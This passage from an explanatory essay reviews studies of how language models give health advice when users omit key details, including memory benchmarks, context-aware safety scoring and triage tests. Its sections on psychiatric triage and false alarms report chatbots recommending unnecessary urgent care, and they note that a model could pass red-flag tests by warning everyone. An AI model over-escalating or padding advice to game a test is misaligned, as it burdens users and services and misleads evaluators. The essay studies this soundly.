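*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) has 125 tasks, each pairing a personal fact with a later question that doesn't mention the fact but whose right answer depends on it. In one example, a user mentions owning a cat and weeks later asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are poisonous to cats. The researchers inserted each fact into a long chat history and added 38 more conversations. They then asked GPT-5 mini, a model from 2025, to recall the fact and to answer the question that depended on it.

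| How the fact reached the model | Recalled when asked directly | Applied to the indirect question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placed next to the question | – | 84.0% |
| In a short user profile that the model always sees | 98.4% | 68.8% |
| Through the best of six memory systems | 96.8% | 14.4% |

Most memory systems search the stored text for passages that resemble the new question, and a note about a cat doesn't resemble a question about flowers. Across the six systems, the fact reached the model in at most 12% of cases, so nearly all the failures happened before the model could use the fact. Asking an assistant what it remembers is a poor check, because the question supplies the words to search for.

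These figures overstate how often memory would fail in general, because Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks in which the fact resembled the question too closely. Weight loss and backache are both about health, so a search might connect them more easily than it would connect cats and centrepieces. The six systems are research and open-source designs, not the memory features of ChatGPT or Claude. The test also had no penalty for needless warnings, so an assistant that warned everyone could have scored well.

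Long histories can make a model less accurate even when it receives all the text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MedMemoryBench*, simulated a year of consultations for each of 20 patients with chronic diseases and planted facts such as allergies near the start. They then added about 200 more consultations per patient, some on general health topics and others on behalf of relatives. A model that received the full history answered 51.6% of questions correctly before the additions and 38.8% after them. On open-ended questions that required it to respect the patient's own constraints, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 25.6%. Some of this loss could come from length alone, since the number of consultations tripled and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

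### Withholding the detail

If Ruth never mentions her weight loss, her message is the same as Ann's. A model then can't tell the two women apart, so a tester can't fault it for sending them the same first reply.

In the earlier worked example, 100 of 100,000 people had the condition, and 1,049 people had the detail that raised the risk to 4.8%. For someone who has said nothing about the detail, 0.1% is the correct estimate, so a model that bases its answer on 0.1% has not updated incorrectly. This estimate is slightly too high if people tend to volunteer the detail. If 60% of those who had it said so unprompted, the risk for someone who didn't mention it would be about 0.07%.

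The model may still have given poor advice, because it could have asked about the detail. One question would separate the 1,049 people with the detail from the other 98,951, whose risk is 0.05%. Referring everyone who says yes would find 50 people with the condition and cause 999 false alarms. At NICE's 3% threshold, one missed case is as bad as about 32 false alarms, so the net gain is equivalent to preventing about 19 missed cases. Asking 100,000 people one short question is surely less of a burden than missing 19 cases. The same can't be said of asking each of them about thirty possible red flags, so a model has to choose the few questions most likely to change its advice.

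The tester sends the message without the red flag and sorts the replies into three groups: questions about the missing detail, conditional advice that covers it, and advice that assumes a typical person. If the reply is a question, the tester answers from a script and scores the advice that follows.

The scripted replies should answer only what the model asked. Ruth may not think of her weight loss as a symptom, so "Any other symptoms?" might not bring it up, whereas "Have you lost weight without trying?" would. Conditional advice should be judged just as strictly. It would help Ruth if it named the weight loss, as in "See a doctor this week if you've lost weight without meaning to", but not if it said only "see a doctor if anything worries you". The tester should also run Ann's script, in which the answer is no, and count the questions, so that a model can't pass by asking every user a long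 list of them.

### What people left out in the Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested language models with ordinary people supplying the information. Their randomised trial, led from Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, had 1,298 participants in the UK. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, chose a level of care from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

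| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The control group chose the right care about as often as the people with models, and was better at naming conditions.

Some of the gap comes from what people didn't tell the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. The larger drop came afterwards, when people left those conditions out of their answers. Better questions from the models would have addressed only the first drop.

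Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the person never added more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

Two participants described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as inconsistency, but it is also close to a natural paired test of that one detail. Sudden onset is a red flag for this kind of bleed, so GPT-4o was right to give it weight. The other reply was wrong because the remaining symptoms, which also fit meningitis, were alarming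 enough to need urgent care. Asking how the headache began would have revealed the missing fact.

The participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone in real pain might say more or less than they did. Replacing them with a model doesn't solve this problem. When GPT-4o played the patient, it chose the right care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its results for each scenario barely predicted those of real people. Researchers can use a scripted patient to test whether a model asks a good question, but they need real people to find out which details people leave out.

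### Do models ask?

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades replies to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. The leading models of the time did worse at seeking context than at emergency referrals, two of the benchmark's categories.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested how models respond when a patient leaves out a risk factor. The patient had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, but at first reported only vomiting. Even with an added instruction meant to improve the consultation, only one model asked about major medical conditions, and none asked about diabetes or insulin. In three further runs, the patient gave clinical information only in answer to questions, and diabetes didn't come up until the script revealed it. Once told about the skipped insulin, all the models recognised the danger and gave more urgent advice. The number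 of runs was small, but this is the clearest evidence that a model can respond well to a warning sign and still fail a person who doesn't mention it.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt that instructs models to identify missing information that could change the answer, ask focused questions when needed, and state their assumptions. All four models tested scored higher with this prompt on HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench. The prompt also instructed the models to check requests for mistaken premises, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from asking questions.

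People don't seem to mind much when a model asks them for details. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google with 163 people who brought their own health questions. The participants valued being asked, even when it delayed the answer by several turns.

Models can state high confidence even when information is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in each of 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Every other option was wrong, but GPT-5 chose the new option 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. GPT-5's average stated confidence was 69% and GPT-4o's was 86%.

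This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions still contained all the patient's details and only the right answer was removed. A model that worked out the diagnosis had no accurate option to choose. In a second experiment, the researchers added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, and the models' confidence hardly changed. No details were missing there either, so GPT-5, which was right 82–84% of the time and about 80% confident, had little reason to change its confidence. A better test would delete the decisive detail from the case, keep all the options, and check whether confidence falls.

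### Rating the same advice with and without the person's details

When a detail is missing from the conversation, the reply may look good to anyone who doesn't know it. Evaluators can rate a reply without knowing anything about the person who asked (context-blind scoring) or rate the same reply for a particular person (context-aware scoring). The difference between the two scores shows how much risk a general answer can hide.

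In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on questions about health and personal finance. They based the questions on Reddit posts and removed all personal details. To create user profiles, they recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. These recruits invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and described each with 14 facts, including age, income, debt, health, family and social network. High vulnerability meant having several problems that made one another worse. The researchers kept three profiles at each level for each of eight themes, such as debt, home ownership, weight and stress.

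Three models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the questions without seeing the profiles. OpenAI's o3 then rated every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without a profile and then with one. The table gives the range of average scores across the three models.

| Subject | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
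| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |
| Finance | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |

For highly vulnerable users, identical advice fell from about 5, which the scale calls safe, to about 3, somewhat unsafe.

One of these users, a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommended eating fewer calories than the body uses, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. This advice is sensible for many adults but dangerous for her. The reply's last line told anyone with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional, but she would have read the whole plan by then.

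The finance example is less convincing. A delivery driver with two children, no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt asked whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The researchers call the reply harmful because it suggested first putting the money in a savings account, where it would earn far less than the debt was costing. But the reply suggested the account as a place to keep the money while he decided. The next step included paying off any expensive debt, and the reply ended with questions about debts and emergency savings. A score of 2 or 3 seems harsh for a conditional answer that covered the driver's main problem, though he might have found the language hard to follow.

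The models had no personal details to weigh, so none of this shows that they gave such details too little weight. A second experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the message, ranked either by how relevant professionals thought they were or by how likely users said they were to mention them. The two rankings were similar. With five facts, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. The gap between context-blind and context-aware scores narrowed from about 2 points to 1.4 in health, and from 1.8 to 0.8 in finance.

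The gap may remain because the models made too little use of the five facts, or because the judge marked them down for the nine they still didn't know. Giving the judge only the five disclosed facts would rule out the second explanation, so the experiment would test whether the models underweight the facts they have.

### Real conversations in four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied nearly the same scoring method to real people's conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full chat histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026 and contained 15,555 health conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7, and the researchers called a conversation high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or below. When Gemini rated the replies without knowledge of the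 user, 21–26% of conversations were high-risk, depending on the country.

For the context-aware scores, GPT-5 mini extracted lasting health-related facts from each user's earlier conversations, such as chronic illnesses, habits and family circumstances. This was possible only where earlier conversations contained such facts, which left 5,657 conversations from 427 users. The main results come from this smaller group, which was already riskier than average.

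| Country | Conversations rescored | High-risk without the profile | High-risk with the profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

With the profile, the share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Of the conversations that had looked low-risk, 26% became high-risk. Far fewer moved the other way, with 6–10% of the high-risk conversations becoming low-risk.

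The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 points. In one conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting to tone muscles, and the judge rated the risk of injury as minor. The user's earlier conversations mentioned surgery on the small intestine, which makes a hernia from heavy lifting a serious danger. A tester who wrote cases only about symptoms would miss this kind of failure, because nothing in a question about muscle tone suggests that medical history matters.

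### Is the rise real?

A model produced all these scores, and no clinician checked them. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one, such as a missing referral or an unsafe dose. But those conversations were high-risk under context-blind scoring, so the check provides little evidence about conversations that became high-risk only with a profile.

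Having a profile might also make the judge harsher, whatever the profile contains. The context-aware prompt had the judge go through the user's characteristics and, for nearly all of them, consider what risks, limits or barriers they created. It also let the judge take a point off for highly vulnerable users. (Kempermann and colleagues' prompt had the same rule, which could account for up to half of their two-point drop.) The rule can't fully explain the lower scores, since 12–15% of the conversations lost three points or more.

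Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the judge also rated the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of the safeguards, using the same scales in both prompts. All three ratings moved towards greater risk when the judge saw the profile. This is weaker support than it seems, because the judge gave those ratings after analysing the profile. If the analysis had made it more wary, all three would have shifted in the same direction.

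To settle much of this, the tester could score each reply again with the profile of a different user from the same country. If that profile raised the high-risk share nearly as much as the user's own, most of the effect would come from giving the judge any profile at all. Kempermann and colleagues' results give some reason to expect otherwise, since profiles of low-vulnerability users left scores level or raised them. However, their prompt also let the judge add a point for such users.

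Scoring each conversation twice without any profile would show how many low-risk conversations cross the threshold by chance. Such crossings are more likely when only the worst reply counts. Chance probably doesn't explain the overall rise, because scores fell about three times as often as they rose, but it could inflate the one-in-four figure.

The main objection here is that ChatGPT may not have known the facts in the profile. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe the profile as what the model could plausibly have known. But ChatGPT had no memory between conversations until 2024, users can switch the memory off, and the study doesn't report who had it on. Even with memory on, the model may have received a distorted version of those facts. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), ChatGPT's memory turns passing health questions into lasting facts about the user and drops details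 such as when the problem occurred.

Subject to doubts about the judge, the study shows that advice which looks safe is often unsafe for the person who receives it. It can't show how often ChatGPT had the relevant fact and gave it too little weight, because researchers would need to know exactly what text the model received. The harm to the user is the same whether the model lacked the fact or underweighted it. Safeguards that draw on a stored profile might prevent some of that harm, but they would reduce privacy.

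### When a general answer is the right policy

Developers know that their models usually can't tell who is asking. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best overall. It applies this mainly to requests that a few senders might misuse to harm others, but the reasoning applies equally when the sender is the one in danger. When a model replies to Ann, it is in effect setting a policy for everyone who sends the same message.

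The best policy for all those people may differ from the best answer for the most typical of them. In the worked example, about 1 in 95 senders has the detail that changes the advice. Reassurance alone would suit the other 94, but adding one line about the detail would suit nearly everyone. A general answer without such a line is defensible when the remaining red flags are so rare or so weak that asking about them would take more attention than it is worth.

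OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to the constitution, says that a model talking with a user should weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking. In one of its examples, a user tells a medical assistant that their back hurts when they sit for a while. The recommended reply names some common causes, lists signs of something more serious, including fever, leg weakness and weight loss, and suggests painkillers and exercise if the user has none of these signs.

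That reply would serve both Ann and Ruth, as long as Ruth reads the list and recognises herself in it. It would be a poor reply if she had already mentioned her weight loss. Everyone who might send a message mentioning it has lost weight, so the reply should recommend seeing a doctor promptly.

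## Checking for false alarms and reliance on irrelevant details

A chatbot that told everyone to see a doctor urgently would pass any test made up only of red-flag cases, but it would raise many false alarms. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage advice to patients, notes that needless urgent advice adds to crowding in emergency departments, which is associated with delays and worse outcomes for other patients. A test therefore needs matched controls, which are cases that resemble the red-flag cases but call for less urgent advice.

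### Separating discrimination from caution

Suppose model A recommends urgent care in 95% of red-flag cases and 80% of matched controls, while model B does so in 80% and 10%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, calls these percentages the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. It combines them into two measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

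c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of case. The criterion, c, is how much evidence it takes for the model to escalate, and a negative c means that it escalates readily.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.8 | 2.1 |
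| Criterion (c) | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct if every case has a red flag | 95% | 80% |
| Correct if 90% of cases do | 87.5% | 81% |
| Correct if half of cases do | 57.5% | 85% |

Model A scores higher on any test with few controls, although it is much worse at telling controls from the other cases. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) similarly notes that a model inspecting damaged buildings can raise its score just by condemning more of them if most of the buildings in the test are dangerous.

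A developer can often shift a model's criterion, but that won't make up for poor discrimination. If the developer shifted model B's criterion so that it caught 95% of red flags, its false-alarm rate would rise to about 32%, still far below model A's 80%. Model A would catch only 32% of red flags if its criterion were shifted to limit false alarms to 10% of controls.

As they stand, model A could still be safer than model B. NICE's 3% threshold implies that one missed case is as bad as 32 false alarms. If that is right, model A does less harm whenever more than about 13% of the people asking need urgent care. A more cautious version of model B would be better than either.

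Real models also differ in these two ways. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small open models that had nearly the same accuracy, 65% and 64%, on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Altering the internal activity of several models made them readier to act without significantly changing how well they could tell when they should.

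A tester who also has the model's risk estimates can work out its threshold. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) does this for emergency triage. It takes a model's own probabilities and finds how many needless referrals must count as equal to one missed emergency to best explain the model's decisions.

The formula for d′ assumes that the model's impressions of the two kinds of case are equally spread out, which may not be true. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that the AUC needs no such assumption. The tester can calculate the AUC if the model rates urgency on a scale instead of answering yes or no.

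### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* reports the largest recent test with cases at every level of urgency. Researchers chose 28 combinations of a mental health condition and a danger, such as depression and risk to dependent children. GPT-5.4 wrote a vignette for each combination at each of four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment, and a psychiatrist checked all 112. The chatbots, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received every relevant fact in one message and chose a level.

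The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). The other 763 of their 786 errors (97.1%) were over-triage. They over-triaged 54% of routine cases, 80% of cases that needed an assessment within a week, and 48% of those that needed one within 24–48 hours. They never under-triaged a case from the last two groups.

The published counts allow a rough calculation of d′ and c for individual chatbots, using the cases that could wait 24–48 hours as controls for the emergencies. (The calculation adds half a case to each outcome, since a hit rate of 100% would make d′ infinite.)

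| Model | Emergencies sent to emergency care | Controls sent to emergency care | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 of 28 | 21 of 28 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 28 | 16 of 28 | 1.9 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 of 28 | 7 of 28 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 of 28 | 2 of 28 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

On a test made up only of emergencies, GPT-5.4 would have a perfect score and Llama 4 Maverick would look dangerous, but there is no sign that GPT-5.4 was better at telling an emergency from cases that fall just short of one. With 28 cases of each kind, the differences in d′ could be due to chance, but the gap in c between those two models is too large to be.

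The researchers found the same pattern in their own analysis of all four levels. The chatbots ranked the vignettes by urgency about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.87, but their accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. They differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. The researchers worked out a relabelling for each chatbot, such as reading "within 24–48 hours" as "within a week", and applied it to that chatbot's answers to newly written messages about the same vignettes. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot caught fewer emergencies. Because the vignettes were the same, the relabelling might work less well on new ones.

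Some of the over-triage may come from errors in the answer key. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes independently, and when they disagreed with the key, they often recommended faster care. On the cases where at least three quarters of the clinicians chose the same level, the over-triage rate was 36% when measured against the key and 23% when measured against the clinicians' ratings. Most of the errors (85%) were still too urgent by the clinicians' ratings.

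Chatbots didn't lean towards caution in every test. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao under-triaged 10%, 16% and 22% of cases, respectively, and over-triaged 8%, 9% and 11%. ChatGPT Health, as described earlier, often made both kinds of error. The answer format doesn't seem to explain the psychiatric result, because the chatbots still over-triaged 40% of cases and under-triaged only 1.4% when the researchers asked for a single sentence of advice without listing the triage levels.

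### Missed emergencies without a standard warning sign

The 23 missed emergencies came from only nine vignettes. The one chatbots missed most often, seven times out of 15, described someone with severe panic who had barely eaten for five days, had hardly slept, and could not stay safe alone. The chatbots recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours, and in their explanations they gave more weight to the absence of a suicidal plan, psychosis or physical collapse than to the person's inability to meet basic needs.

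Five chatbots missed a case of sudden confusion in a person with advanced dementia who was refusing food, fluids and essential medication. One pointed out that there was no stroke or chest pain. In another case, a depressed single parent could no longer feed or supervise three young children, and a chatbot gave more weight to the parent's lack of intent to self-harm than to the children's needs.

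These chatbots treated a missing red flag as stronger evidence of safety than it was. Suppose half of people in a psychiatric emergency have a suicidal plan and 5% of other people do (both figures are invented). The absence of a plan then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, so it only about halves the odds of an emergency. Several days without food or sleep could easily outweigh that.

The chatbots compared the person with a typical emergency and discounted the details that made this case dangerous, which is close to the fault that the paired tests are meant to detect. The evidence is the chatbots' written explanations, which may not reflect what determined their answers. In at least one case, the urgency level didn't match the advice, since two chatbots chose "within 24–48 hours" for a confused man with hypothermia and a head injury while recommending immediate hospital care. A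 test that uses only textbook red flags would miss failures to recognize atypical emergencies, so some of its dangerous cases should lack the best-known sign.

### Unnecessary care and changes of tone

A model can also raise or miss an alarm because of how a message sounds. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians on three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B, MedGemma-27B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or 2025. Three physicians judged each original case, and their majority answer served as the answer key.

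Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the cases to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more anxious and hesitant. The rewrites often increased the rate of unnecessary recommendations. GPT-4o had been slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases, at 91.7% against 90.5%, but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the tone became colourful, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16.

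Some changes in advice could be reasonable when the tone changes, because someone who writes "I think my chest might be hurting" has given weaker evidence of chest pain than someone who says it hurts. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for both versions. Averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, accuracy on these cases still fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma, 3.5 for Llama, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek.

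The physicians' accuracy on the same cases rose by 0.8 points, but that comparison is unfair to the models because the researchers kept only the cases on which the physicians held steady. The models' losses are still informative, since the correct answers are the same in both versions. The two largest losses are much larger than the rest, so this looks more like a weakness of particular models than of language models in general. MedGemma was the steadiest of the five models under changes of tone but also the least accurate on the original cases, so steadiness alone is a poor sign of quality.

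### Adding one social detail

The earlier example about speaking English came from Aljohani and colleagues' audit of children's emergency visits. They also added many other details to the same 352 cases, one at a time. The prompt told the models to judge only the child's clinical condition and listed the kinds of detail to ignore, including race, insurance and housing. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B still changed its rating.

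| Added detail | Rated more urgent | Rated less urgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 7% | 9% |
| Black | 9% | 11% |
| Speaks English | 5% | 14% |
| Needs an interpreter | 17% | 9% |
| Stable housing | 1% | 18% |
| Homeless or unstable housing | 16% | 3% |
| Concerns about safety at home | 33% | 2% |

Naming a race changed the rating in 16–19% of cases, but "White" and "Black" had similar effects, so most of that change came from adding any racial label. By contrast, stable housing made the rating less urgent and homelessness made it more urgent, so the model was responding to what the detail meant. The totals don't show this difference, because race and housing changed the rating in nearly the same share of cases.

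Larger models did not give steadier ratings. Across all the added details, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, changed its rating 41% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen2.5-7B. Random variation can't explain this, since GPT-OSS-120B gave identical ratings in all five runs of an unchanged case. On short textbook vignettes, demographic details changed 26% of its ratings instead of 53%, so testing only on such vignettes would underestimate the problem.

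Some of these changes may be justified. The main measure of bias used by Aljohani and colleagues excluded details such as an ambulance arrival, a recent hospital stay and worries about safety at home, because each can be relevant to how urgently a child needs care. Homelessness should not affect a rating of the child's condition, but it could justify changing advice to rest at home for a week.

### Base-rate neglect in language models

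Base-rate neglect also causes false alarms, and researchers have tested models for it with the problems that psychologists use on people. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model answered ten questions about beliefs, including one on base-rate neglect, and the researchers collected 100 answers to each question. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, Llama 3 70B to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Some of Claude 3 Opus's answers to the base-rate question matched neither Bayes' rule nor the usual human mistake.

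Other results are less favourable. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports that models gave more weight to personality traits than to a base rate stated in the prompt, much as Kahneman and Tversky's volunteers did when judging whether someone was an engineer or a lawyer. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that misleading cues shifted the answers of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B by 3 to 8 percentage points on average. But they pooled base-rate problems with other kinds, such as problems about irrelevant starting numbers and sunk costs, so their figures don't isolate base-rate neglect. None of these results covers a leading model of 2026.

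Good scores on the classic problems may also reflect memory. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats a famous example in which 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Textbooks have printed this problem for decades, so a model could recall the answer without working it out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs that six models had memorised, on average, 72.5% of the questions it sampled from a widely used exam set, and most of the models did worse when the questions were reworded. The study didn't cover base-rate problems, but those are at least as well known as the exam questions.

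Changing the numbers is an easy check. If 12% of the women have cancer, the correct answer to the mammogram problem becomes 52%, and a model that still answers 7% is repeating the answer to the original problem. The tester can check advice in a similar way, by keeping the evidence the same, describing a rare disease in one version and a common one in another, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

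Earlier models also got base rates wrong by exaggerating differences between groups. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* had GPT-4 invent patients for each of 15 heart and circulation conditions. Of the 1,000 invented patients with heart failure, 901 were men, compared with about half of real patients. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of the 15 conditions. GPT-4o did somewhat better, over-representing men in 11 conditions and women in the other four.

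Inventing a patient is a different task from advising one, but if a model used the same proportions in its advice, being a woman would have a likelihood ratio for heart failure of about 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The model would divide a woman's odds by about five when her sex should hardly change them. There is also some evidence of unequal advice. In 2024, Zack and colleagues reported that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from under-represented racial groups, according to the review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*.

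### When group membership is a legitimate risk factor

A tester who penalised a model whenever its answer changed with age, sex or race would make a different mistake. NICE uses age to decide who needs a scan after a CA125 test, and a model that ignored Ruth's age would misjudge her risk. But people object to some inferences from group statistics even when the arithmetic is right, and models have learned to produce similar objections.

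Vitali and Banaji tested both attitudes in a single session. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first estimated whether a man or a woman was the pilot, given that one of them had spoken to air traffic control, and both models used the fact that most pilots are men. They then read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and that someone had called the man more likely to be a doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7, Claude rated this judgement 1 for fairness every time and 1 for accuracy in 99.6% of sessions. GPT-4o's median rating was 2, while people's medians in an earlier experiment were 3 or 4.

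Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' answers are partly defensible on accuracy. In the related experiment described earlier, the models estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is right, anyone who has performed surgery is a doctor, the man and the woman are equally likely to be one, and the person the models criticised was wrong. This defence is weaker for the inference about butchers, which the models also condemned, because people in other jobs sometimes carve a pig, so the base rate still matters.

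Differences in who is harmed by an error probably explain much of the disagreement. Someone who guesses that a woman is a nurse may treat her unfairly, and she gains nothing from the guess. When Ruth asks about her own back, she benefits if the model uses her age correctly. A model that applied its caution about stereotypes to her question would withhold an inference she needs.

Group membership can still be a poor guide to an individual's risk. It may add nothing once the other facts are known, as with grey hair and age in the earlier example. The recorded rates may also reflect past treatment more than illness. Aljohani and colleagues cite an algorithm that used past healthcare spending as a measure of need and gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, because less had been spent on their care.

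A test can count a group detail as a risk factor if good evidence shows that it changes the risk after accounting for the other facts in the case. Testers should decide this before running any model, and should report disputed details, such as race, separately. Otherwise, a single score for "irrelevant details" would mix bias with sound medical judgement.

### How one model can make both errors

A model can overreact to tone or housing and also give too little weight to red flags. Both errors can result from reacting to every worrying detail by about the same amount.

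Suppose a model multiplies the odds by 5 whenever a message mentions something that sounds alarming. If the starting risk is 0.5%, its estimate will always be 2.5%. That is too high for a detail with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, such as night pain in someone with a backache, because the correct risk is still about 0.5%. It is far too low for a detail with a ratio of 50, which raises the correct risk to 20%. This model would have a low slope in the straight-line plot described earlier, even though it reacts to irrelevant details.

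Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in simpler decisions. They asked open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, and varied how much the tool would help. The models distinguished harmful actions from helpful ones, but none was reliably more likely to approve an action that helped a lot than one that helped a little.

A model can also react strongly to whichever detail stands out and neglect the rest. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested models on real cases of chest pain and describes failures in which a single test value decided the diagnosis. Emergency physicians instead start from the patient's history and then update their judgment based on how the results change over time. In a message like Ruth's, a vivid description of the pain could similarly lead a model to pay less attention to a passing remark about weight.

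Responding too weakly to red flags and responding to irrelevant details both lower a model's d′, which is the difference between its average responses to red-flag cases and controls, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the difference is 2 units and the standard deviation is 1, d′ is 2. Halving the response to red flags reduces the difference to 1. If changes in tone and irrelevant details also double the variance, the standard deviation rises to about 1.4 and d′ falls to about 0.7. To tell the two causes apart, testers have to reword each case several times without changing the facts and measure how much the advice varies.

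The most revealing controls include the same detail in a case where it matters and a case where it doesn't. Dong and colleagues built their test this way, asking about a humidifier in a dry room and in a damp one. For health advice, the tester could start with the earlier pair of 55-year-olds with a cough, one who has smoked and one who hasn't. A second pair would differ in the same way but have a sprained ankle instead of a cough. Smoking should change the advice about the cough but not about the ankle. A model that reacts to the mere mention of smoking will give more cautious advice about both.

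## Correcting the fault and testing again

A remedy for one fault may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Telling a model to start from a base rate should help if the model ignores base rates, but could reinforce the fault in a model that already gives Ruth advice suited to a typical person. The table lists the remedies most likely to help with each fault.

| Fault | Remedies |
| --- | --- |
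| Wrong starting rate | An instruction to begin with a base rate, or a risk calculator |
| Detail not noticed | A calculator that requires the detail, or a check of the draft against known facts |
| Detail given too little weight | A calculator, or training on examples of correct updating |
| Advice doesn't follow from the risk | Training on decisions, or reasoning before answering |
| Detail never mentioned | Questions to the user |

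### Instructions to start from a base rate

Skilled human forecasters often start with how frequently similar events have happened, then adjust for the specific case. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether advising models to do the same helps them. They asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer 100 yes-or-no questions about future events, using a plain prompt and 37 variations of it.

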